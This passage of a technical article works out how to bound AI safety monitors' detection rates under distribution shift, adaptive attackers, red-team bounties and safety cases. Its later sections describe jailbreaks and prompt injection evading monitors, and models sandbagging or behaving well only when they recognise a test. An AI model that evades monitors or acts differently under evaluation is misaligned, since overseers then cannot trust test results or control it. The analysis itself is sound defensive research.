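2. Divide both by the larger ratio. The tester will keep each type A case with probability 0.107 and every type B case.
3. Make the random choices without looking at which cases the monitor caught.
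4. Calculate the exact lower bound from the cases that remain.

On average, 286 of the 1,000 cases remain, of which about 30% are type A. If the monitor catches 244 of them, the lower bound is 81.4%. The binomial calculation is exact, but the bound is still wrong if the shares are incorrect. A large ratio also leaves few cases, and with a ratio of 20, only about 50 of the 1,000 would remain, fewer than the 59 needed to show a detection rate of 95%.

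If the operator doesn't know the live shares, the safest option is to report the lowest bound for any type. Here that is the 95% bound for type B, 74.7%, which is valid for every mixture of A and B. It needs no correction for the number of types, just as none is needed when a monitor must pass in every category.

| Method | What the operator must know | Lower bound for live traffic (true rate 85.4%) |
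|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 93.0%, which is too high |
| Total variation | The distance between the populations | 43.0% |
| Worst category | A complete list of types | 74.7% |
| Largest ratio | An upper limit on the ratio, here 3.5 | 75.5% |
| Reweighting | The live share of each type | 80.6% |
| Rejection sampling | The live and test share of each type | About 81.4% |

None of these methods can estimate the detection rate for a kind of harm that the test set left out. Reweighting needs a detection rate for each kind and has none for the new one, and a program that rescales the known shares to 100% will omit the new kind without warning. Rejection sampling can only discard test cases. The category with the lowest detection rate in the test may not have the lowest rate in use. The operator has to test the new kind or count every case of it as missed.

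### How far detection has fallen in practice

Three papers from 2026 measured the same monitors on different sets of harmful cases. In all three, something besides the data also changed.

| Monitor | Higher result | Lower result | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% of violations in a curated set of 60 tool calls | 54% of 35 AgentDojo injections | 9%, then 10% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.4% of 512 split-up harmful tasks | 49.1% of 1,881 prompt injections | At most 10% on each |
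| Qwen3Guard | 69.3% of the same 512 tasks | 24.2% of the same 1,881 injections | At most 10% on each |
| Llama Guard 3 and Beaver | Violations of policy clauses covered in training | About 12 points lower on an added clause | 4.9% and 1.8% overall |

The first row comes from Ray, who used Llama Guard 3's own safe-or-unsafe verdicts in both tests, so the threshold stayed the same. The 54% is 19 of 35 injections, which is a small sample, but the 95% upper bound is only about 69%.

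The task changed as well. The curated cases were tool calls, while the AgentDojo cases were bare instructions with no tool call or history. Whether such an instruction is an attack can depend on who gave it, which isn't always clear from the text. Ray attributes Llama Guard's drop to its training on harmful content, which only partly covers violations of an agent's rules. But the AUC of a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also fell, from 0.998 on the curated set to about 0.81 on AgentDojo. Missing context may explain part of the drop.

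A separate experiment supports this explanation. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and instructions. In one case of each pair the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted data. A monitor that saw only the call could do no better than chance. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that was also shown the source ranked the pairs correctly 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half.

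Pramod and colleagues measured how much the detection rates of Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard drop from one group of transcripts to another. In the first group, a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and in the second, an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a tool's output. They chose a separate threshold for each group, so the drops don't come from using a threshold that suited only one. If the 512 split tasks were independent, the lower bound on Llama Guard 4's detection rate for them would be about 80%, some 31 points above its detection rate on the injections.

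The monitors' task was different here too. Neither monitor has a category for prompt injection, and the harmless transcripts in the injection group contain the same hidden instructions, which the agent ignores. A monitor that reacts to the instructions therefore can't tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own policy raised its detection rate on injections only from 49.1% to 52.0%.

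Changing the question the model was asked made a much larger difference. When Pramod and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 to rate the intent behind the whole conversation, its AUC was 0.960 on split-up tasks but only 0.521, close to chance, on injections. When they asked it to rate the agent's latest action instead, its AUC was 0.952 on split-up tasks and 0.985 on injections.

The same benchmark includes a shift in the data alone. Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests between the steps of the harmful tasks and tested the monitors against the same harmless transcripts. The Gemma monitors' detection rates fell by only one to five percentage points. The contrast suggests that a new task is a greater risk than a moderate change in familiar data, although one language model wrote all of these transcripts, so real traffic may vary more.

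The last row of the table covers a change in policy. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a clause that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. They tested monitors on 16,422 items from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and answers. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, whose training covered only harmful content, had detection rates about 12 percentage points lower on the new clause than on familiar ones. WildGuard, whose training covered such agreement, caught 91% of the violations.

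Sandoval and Topcu then trained a small add-on that uses a monitor's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and reverses the doubtful ones. It brought detection on the new clause to within 1.8 points of the level on familiar clauses. But the overall false-alarm rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0% for Llama Guard 3, and from 1.8% to 8.8% for Beaver, so some of the improvement came from flagging more often.

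### Drift alarms and estimates without labels

A drift alarm compares recent traffic with a reference period and alerts the operator when the two differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no labels for the new traffic, so it can run continuously. Sandoval and Topcu built one from their add-on. Their alarm counts the verdicts that look likely to be wrong, separately for flagged and unflagged outputs, and goes off if either count stays above its reference level.

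One test of the alarm used Llama Guard 3 and ten kinds of harm that the add-on had not seen in training. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items, and the share of a new kind of harm then rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new kind had reached 11.5% of traffic, by which point about 420 items of that kind would have arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no drift.

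The 100 runs used each of the ten kinds ten times, so as evidence of whether the alarm would detect another new kind, they are closer to ten successes out of ten. That supports a lower bound of only 74.1% on the alarm's own detection rate, whereas 100 independent runs would support 97%.

A simpler alarm, which many operators would probably prefer, did about as well. It applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to the monitor's scores. It also detected all 100 campaigns, slightly later (at a typical share of 13.4%), and raised no false alarms in the 90 runs without drift.

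Alarms can become less sensitive as the reference traffic changes. Sandoval and Topcu also ran several campaigns in a row. After each one, they repaired the add-on and included the new kind of harm in the reference traffic. Two later campaigns, one of them fraud, set off no alarm because the reference traffic already contained so much harmful material. These experiments used only simulated drift, so we don't yet know how well the alarm works on real traffic.

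The same add-on can estimate the detection rate without labels. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 outputs and passes 99,000, and the add-on gives an average error probability of 40% for the flags and 0.1% for the passes. The monitor then has an estimated 600 hits and 99 misses, so its estimated detection rate is 600/699, or 85.8%.

The estimate is correct on average only if the error probabilities are calibrated on current traffic. For example, the monitor must be wrong on about 10% of outputs with an error probability of 10%. Sandoval and Topcu prove the result assuming calibration and note that drift can break this assumption. If the passed outputs include 200 more harmful ones of a new kind, and the add-on rates them as safe as the rest, the estimate stays at 85.8% while the true rate is 600/899, or 66.7%. The estimate can therefore help detect problems, but it can't replace a lower bound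 from labelled cases.

### When to test the monitor again

If only the mixture has changed, the operator can reweight the old results. Other changes need new cases:

- If the developer changes the monitor, its threshold or the policy it enforces, the monitor needs a full test.
- If the developer replaces the monitored model or gives it new tools, the test needs harmful outputs from the new system.
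- If the service opens to a new language or region, that group needs its own bound.
- If an audit or incident reveals a kind of harm that the test lacked, the tester should add it as a separate category.
- If a drift alarm goes off, people should label a random sample of recent traffic, because the change may be harmless.

Tests on a fixed schedule are also necessary, because an alarm that stays silent doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

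A retest needs as much care as the original test. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu collected new labels, repaired the add-on and checked it on 300 other items. They accepted the repair if detection had fallen by no more than five points from its level before the drift and false alarms had risen by no more than five. Of 100 repairs, 79 succeeded. But only some of the 300 items were harmful, so the standard error of the measured detection rate was three to seven points, and a repair could easily pass or fail by chance. One repair that failed on 300 items met the same standard on a set of 2,820. Sandoval and Topcu also allowed up to four attempts per alarm on the same 300 items, which gave a poor repair more chances to pass.

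These checks may be adequate for routine maintenance, but they only compare observed rates, so an operator who wants to keep claiming a lower bound has to calculate a new one from fresh harmful cases.

### Is a bound for one population still useful?

Although live traffic never matches a test set exactly, a bound for a stated population is still useful if the operator describes that population and watches for changes. Ray recommends that anyone who publishes a guarantee for a monitor state which population they used for calibration and why live cases should resemble it. The FDA's rule that COVID-19 test labels name the common variant serves the same purpose.

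For the monitor in the phishing example, such a statement might specify the version of the monitored model, the language, the dates of collection and the shares of types A and B. The operator can then work out how much live outputs can change before the bound no longer holds. With lower bounds of 96.7% for type A and 73.7% for type B, the monitor has a guaranteed detection rate of at least 90% as long as type B makes up no more than 29% of harmful live outputs. A regular audit can check that share, and the operator can decide beforehand what to do if it exceeds 29%, such as sending more outputs to human reviewers.

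This works best when change is gradual and the types of harm are already known. The operator may not notice a new kind of harm until an audit or an incident reveals it. Until then, the published bound will be too high if the monitor misses enough of that harm.

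## What does the bound say about adversaries who adapt to the monitor?

In April 2025, OpenAI put a new monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models to stop them from helping people create biological threats, according to Dataconomy's *openai voegt dreigingsfilter toe aan zijn slimste modellen* (2025). OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent about 1,000 hours on the models and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then simulated which of these the monitor would have blocked. It missed four, so its observed detection rate was 98.7%. If the conversations were independent, the lower bound is 97.0%.

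OpenAI simulated the blocking afterwards, so these conversations do not show how the red-teamers would have responded to being blocked. OpenAI notes that the test did not simulate attackers who try new strategies after a block, and says it relies on human monitoring to deal with them.

### Why an average does not limit the worst attack

A lower confidence bound assumes that cases are drawn at random from a fixed population, but once the developer has finalized the monitor, an adaptive adversary chooses cases by looking for ones the monitor misses.

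Suppose the test population contains 100 equally common kinds of attack, and the monitor catches every attack of 99 kinds and none of the last. Its detection rate is 99%, and a large enough test will give a lower bound close to that. An attacker who uses only the last kind is never caught. That kind is 100 times as common in the attacker's traffic as in the test, so the limit on the miss rate based on the ratio between the two populations is 100 × 1%, or 100%. If the test shows only that the miss rate is at most 5%, a ratio of 20 is enough to raise the limit to 100% and make it useless.

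Separate bounds for each known kind of attack do not solve this, because the attacker can invent a new kind.

The attacker also benefits from selection, like a developer who picks the best of 20 monitors on the test cases. If an attacker tries 20 approaches and keeps the one that works best, it will probably do better than the average of the 20.

The ordinary bound is still useful for people who don't adapt, such as the many attackers who may simply copy well-known attacks.

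### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker with no special skill can keep trying. If the monitor's detection rate is D and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of k attempts is 1 − D^k.

| Detection rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 98.7% | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
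| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The monitor needs a detection rate of about 99.95% to keep the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts at or below 5%. By the zero-miss formula, it must catch all 5,841 cases in a test to show this rate with 95% confidence.

An operator can get much of the same protection by ending a user's access at the first detection. With a detection rate of 99%, the attacker then gets something past the monitor only if the monitor misses the first attempt, so the probability falls from 63% to 1%. If the operator waits for the third detection, the probability is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

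Bans also affect innocent users. Suppose the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and these false alarms are independent. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, but only an 8% chance of three or more. Banning users only at the third flag therefore spares most innocent users, while raising the attacker's chance of success only from 1% to 3%. Having a person check each flag before a ban could further reduce wrongful bans.

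Banning an account limits an attacker only to the extent that new accounts are hard to open. An attacker with 100 accounts, each closed at its first detection, again has a 63% chance of getting at least one output past the monitor.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating the same blocked request 100 times may barely improve the chance of getting it past the monitor, but an adversary who learns from each block may need far fewer than 100 attempts.

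The most serious departure from independence comes after the first miss. Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful answers from a system whose monitor has a detection rate of 99%. If misses are independent, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. But if the first miss reveals a weakness the attacker can exploit every time, the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find it and nine more for the remaining answers. Anyone the attacker tells needs only ten attempts, and banning flagged users won't stop them because the monitor flags none of those attempts.

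### Testing attackers instead of outputs

A tester can deal with these problems by sampling attackers instead of outputs. Each test case is a whole attack by one team, with a stated goal and a fixed budget of time and money. The team may retry, learn from blocks and reuse any weakness it finds. The test cases are still independent as long as the teams don't share what they learn. The bound then applies to the share of comparable teams that would fail at that budget, instead of the detection rate.

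If ten independent teams all fail to evade the monitor, the lower bound on the share of such teams that would fail is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. One success among the ten would lower the bound to 61%. Raising it to 95% would require 59 teams, all failing.

A bound of 74% gives only weak assurance against several attackers. If exactly 74.1% of comparable teams would fail, there is a 95% chance that at least one of ten new teams would succeed, and if attackers can share the weakness it found, that one success may be enough for all of them.

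The bound also depends on which teams are recruited, and it may not hold for a team with twice the budget. Testers have no list of future attackers from which to draw a random sample, so they have to argue that the recruited teams are at least as capable as the people the monitor is meant to stop.

### Anthropic's bounty programmes

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes the closest published equivalent of such a test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype monitor on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that reliably gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report.

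About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. None of their 113 reports showed a way to get answers to all ten questions past the monitor. If each active participant counts as one independent attacker, the lower bound on the share of comparable people who would fail with similar effort is 98.3%.

One report did appear to succeed, because a software error let some text through after the monitor had flagged it. According to the paper, the fault was in the surrounding software, not the monitor. A real attacker would still have benefited, and counting the report as a success lowers the bound for the whole system to 97.4%.

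These figures are high, but they apply to people who volunteered for a bounty. According to the paper, its participants represent only some of the possible adversaries, and larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. Even with the bound of 98.3%, up to 170 of every 10,000 comparable attackers could succeed.

The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and stopped more than 95% of a set of automated attacks. But Anthropic did not put that version through the human bounty test, so the paper reports no single monitor that both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and refused little ordinary traffic.

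Cunningham and colleagues filled this gap in 2026 by having people attack four monitors with low refusal rates. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The upper limits in the table are Poisson limits calculated from their counts.

| Monitor | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% upper limit on the rate | Live traffic refused |
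|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.030 | 0.073% |
| One monitor that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.028 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.018 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.024 | 0.050% |

The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries indicates how much effort people needed to find a serious weakness. It does not mean that the monitor missed one harmful output in 198,000, because an attacker may send thousands of queries while developing one attack. The production version's test took an estimated 1,736 hours in total, and the participant who found the only vulnerability needed 30 hours.

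The production version had the lowest observed rate, but this is weak evidence that it is the strongest. The one discovery in its test is compatible with a rate of up to 0.024 per thousand queries, which is higher than the rate observed for the oldest design. If those two monitors were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time. The monitors also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the reward structure before the last two of the four tests.

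The results also depend heavily on who the attackers are. In the bounty test of the two-stage version, no participant found an attack that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bound calculated from the bounty participants' results would not have applied to those experts.

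### When a failed attack is evidence

Ten teams with no relevant skills would probably all fail too. The 74% bound would be correct for teams like them but would be poor evidence that the monitor works. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have succeeded against a less safe system.

Kaur's measure uses two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the system is acceptably safe. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe shrink by a factor of

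((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))^n

Kaur expresses this factor in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The last column of the table shows the effect on someone who initially gives the system a 50% chance of being unsafe.

| What failed | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence | Chance that the system is unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 12% |
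| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 520 fixed test prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 44% |

The attacks in the first three rows succeed equally often against unsafe systems, but a failure in the third row is no evidence that a system is safe, because that attack works equally well on safe ones. One failed campaign of the first kind is better evidence than five of the second, and it would take about 4,400 of the fixed prompts to match it. Kaur chose these probabilities to illustrate the argument and did not measure them.

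Each of the n trials is a whole campaign, not a single prompt. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last, has run one trial. The 198,000 queries sent to Anthropic's production monitor therefore amount to far fewer trials, at most one for each participant or team working separately.

To estimate q₁, the tester needs a positive control, in which the same kind of attack is run on a system known to be unsafe. When testing a monitor, the unsafe system could be an older version or the same monitor with a higher alarm threshold. If ten campaigns out of ten defeat the weaker monitor, the lower bound on q₁ is 74%. Assuming that q₀ is at most 10%, each failed campaign against the real monitor provides at least 1.8 bits of evidence. q₀ is harder to estimate because that requires a system already known to be acceptably safe, but an upper limit is enough for a cautious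 calculation.

Anthropic's results include some evidence of this kind. Participants in the bounty programme found one serious weakness in the production monitor, but they had found 13 in the oldest design, so they could clearly break a weaker system.

*Constitutional Classifiers* also reports what happened when the researchers replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' queries on different versions of the model. About 0.5% of the attacks succeeded with the monitors in place, and about 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training and no monitors. Even a model trained to answer everything gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16%. The paper suggests that red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

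With the monitors, 99.5% of attacks failed, but 86% would have failed without them, so most of the failures can't be credited to the monitors. A fairer figure is the reduction in successful attacks from 14% to 0.5%, or about 96%.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate expected harm, which neither the share of teams that fail nor the evidence in bits measures. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm.

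The estimate takes four steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get them answered. For each person, the developer records how many requests the assistant has fulfilled after a given amount of time.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. To avoid interrupting the main test, it only tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
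4. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into an annual risk.

The last step uses the formula

annual risk = a · H · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, H is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The safeguards change p(t). If someone could make Q useful requests per day without safeguards, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the risk the assistant adds.

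Suppose 20 people a year start a project that needs 60 answers and takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant. Half of them are willing to spend that long, and one in ten of those who finish succeeds, so the expected number of successes is one a year. The developer now adds a monitor with a detection rate of 99%, and each attempt to get past it takes five minutes. If misses are independent, the 60 answers take about 500 extra hours, or 62 working days. If only 5% of the 20 would spend the resulting 92 days, the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year.

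But if the first miss reveals a reusable weakness, the safeguards add only about eight hours to the attacker's work in total, and the expected number of successes stays close to one a year. The detection rate is 99% in both cases, but red-teamers' recorded times would differ, which is a strong reason to measure effort as well as detection.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, which is harder for some than for others:

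- The number of attempts is fixed, and the attempts are independent. A weakness that someone publishes helps every attacker at once and may attract new ones.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. In practice, they could look elsewhere for the answers that the monitor guards best. In the 2025 bounty test, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.
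- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. A user who fears a report to the police may give up sooner, which would make the estimate too high. An assistant that corrects mistakes a novice would never notice could make it too low.

The safety case also requires red-teamers to be more capable, on average, than the novices they represent. That seems achievable with skilled contractors and large bonuses. However, a novice can use a weakness that an expert discovered. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue as long as the assistant is in use, with red-teamers free to search the internet and buy jailbreaks.

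Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because each attempt takes a long time. A developer who fixes the problem or restricts access within one month therefore acts in time. The three-month figure depends on example inputs, and the margin would disappear for any harm that takes only a few days or a few requests. They leave such cases to future work.

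The final risk estimate has no confidence level, because it relies on experts to judge whether each input is conservative. A developer could still calculate a bound for the red-team part. If 59 independent red-teamers each need more than 100 hours to reach the goal, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of comparable attackers would also need more than 100 hours. No similar calculation is available for the number of people who will attempt an attack or the damage they would cause. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

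### Models that recognise a test

The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Clymer and colleagues consider a dramatic difference implausible in their example. They argue that a model with hidden goals would be unlikely to want to help novices cause harm, and that language models did not appear able to hide such goals reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first argument does not apply when a monitor checks for misbehaviour by an AI agent itself. The second dates from 2025, and developers need to check it again for each more capable model.

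OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini already gave some reason for caution. Apollo Research tested whether the models would reason about deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. Both did when the testers gave them a goal, and o3 sometimes did without one.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its tasks in ordinary use, but recognises nine out of ten test tasks and behaves well in those. A test of 299 tasks has a 74% chance of finding no misbehaviour, compared with 5% if the agent behaved as usual. The tester may then have to collect harmful outputs by instructing the agent to misbehave. If those outputs are cruder than the agent's own misbehaviour, the lower bound on the monitor's detection rate will be too high.

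Running more tests may not help. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits how much we can learn from them together. Thousands of test tasks could then be little better than one independent case. A model's ability to recognize tests also weakens the positive control, because a reference model that does not react to being tested will make the attacks look more effective than they are against a model that does.

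A model can adapt to a monitor without recognising that it is being monitored. If a developer trains it with a reward that falls whenever the monitor flags an output, the training may favour harmful outputs that the monitor misses over those it catches. The developer then needs to test the monitor again on outputs from the trained model, and preferably to add a second monitor that was not used in the training.

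A random audit of live traffic is harder for an agent to recognize than a prepared test. The auditors draw their sample after the agent has acted, so it cannot tell in advance which of its actions they will read.
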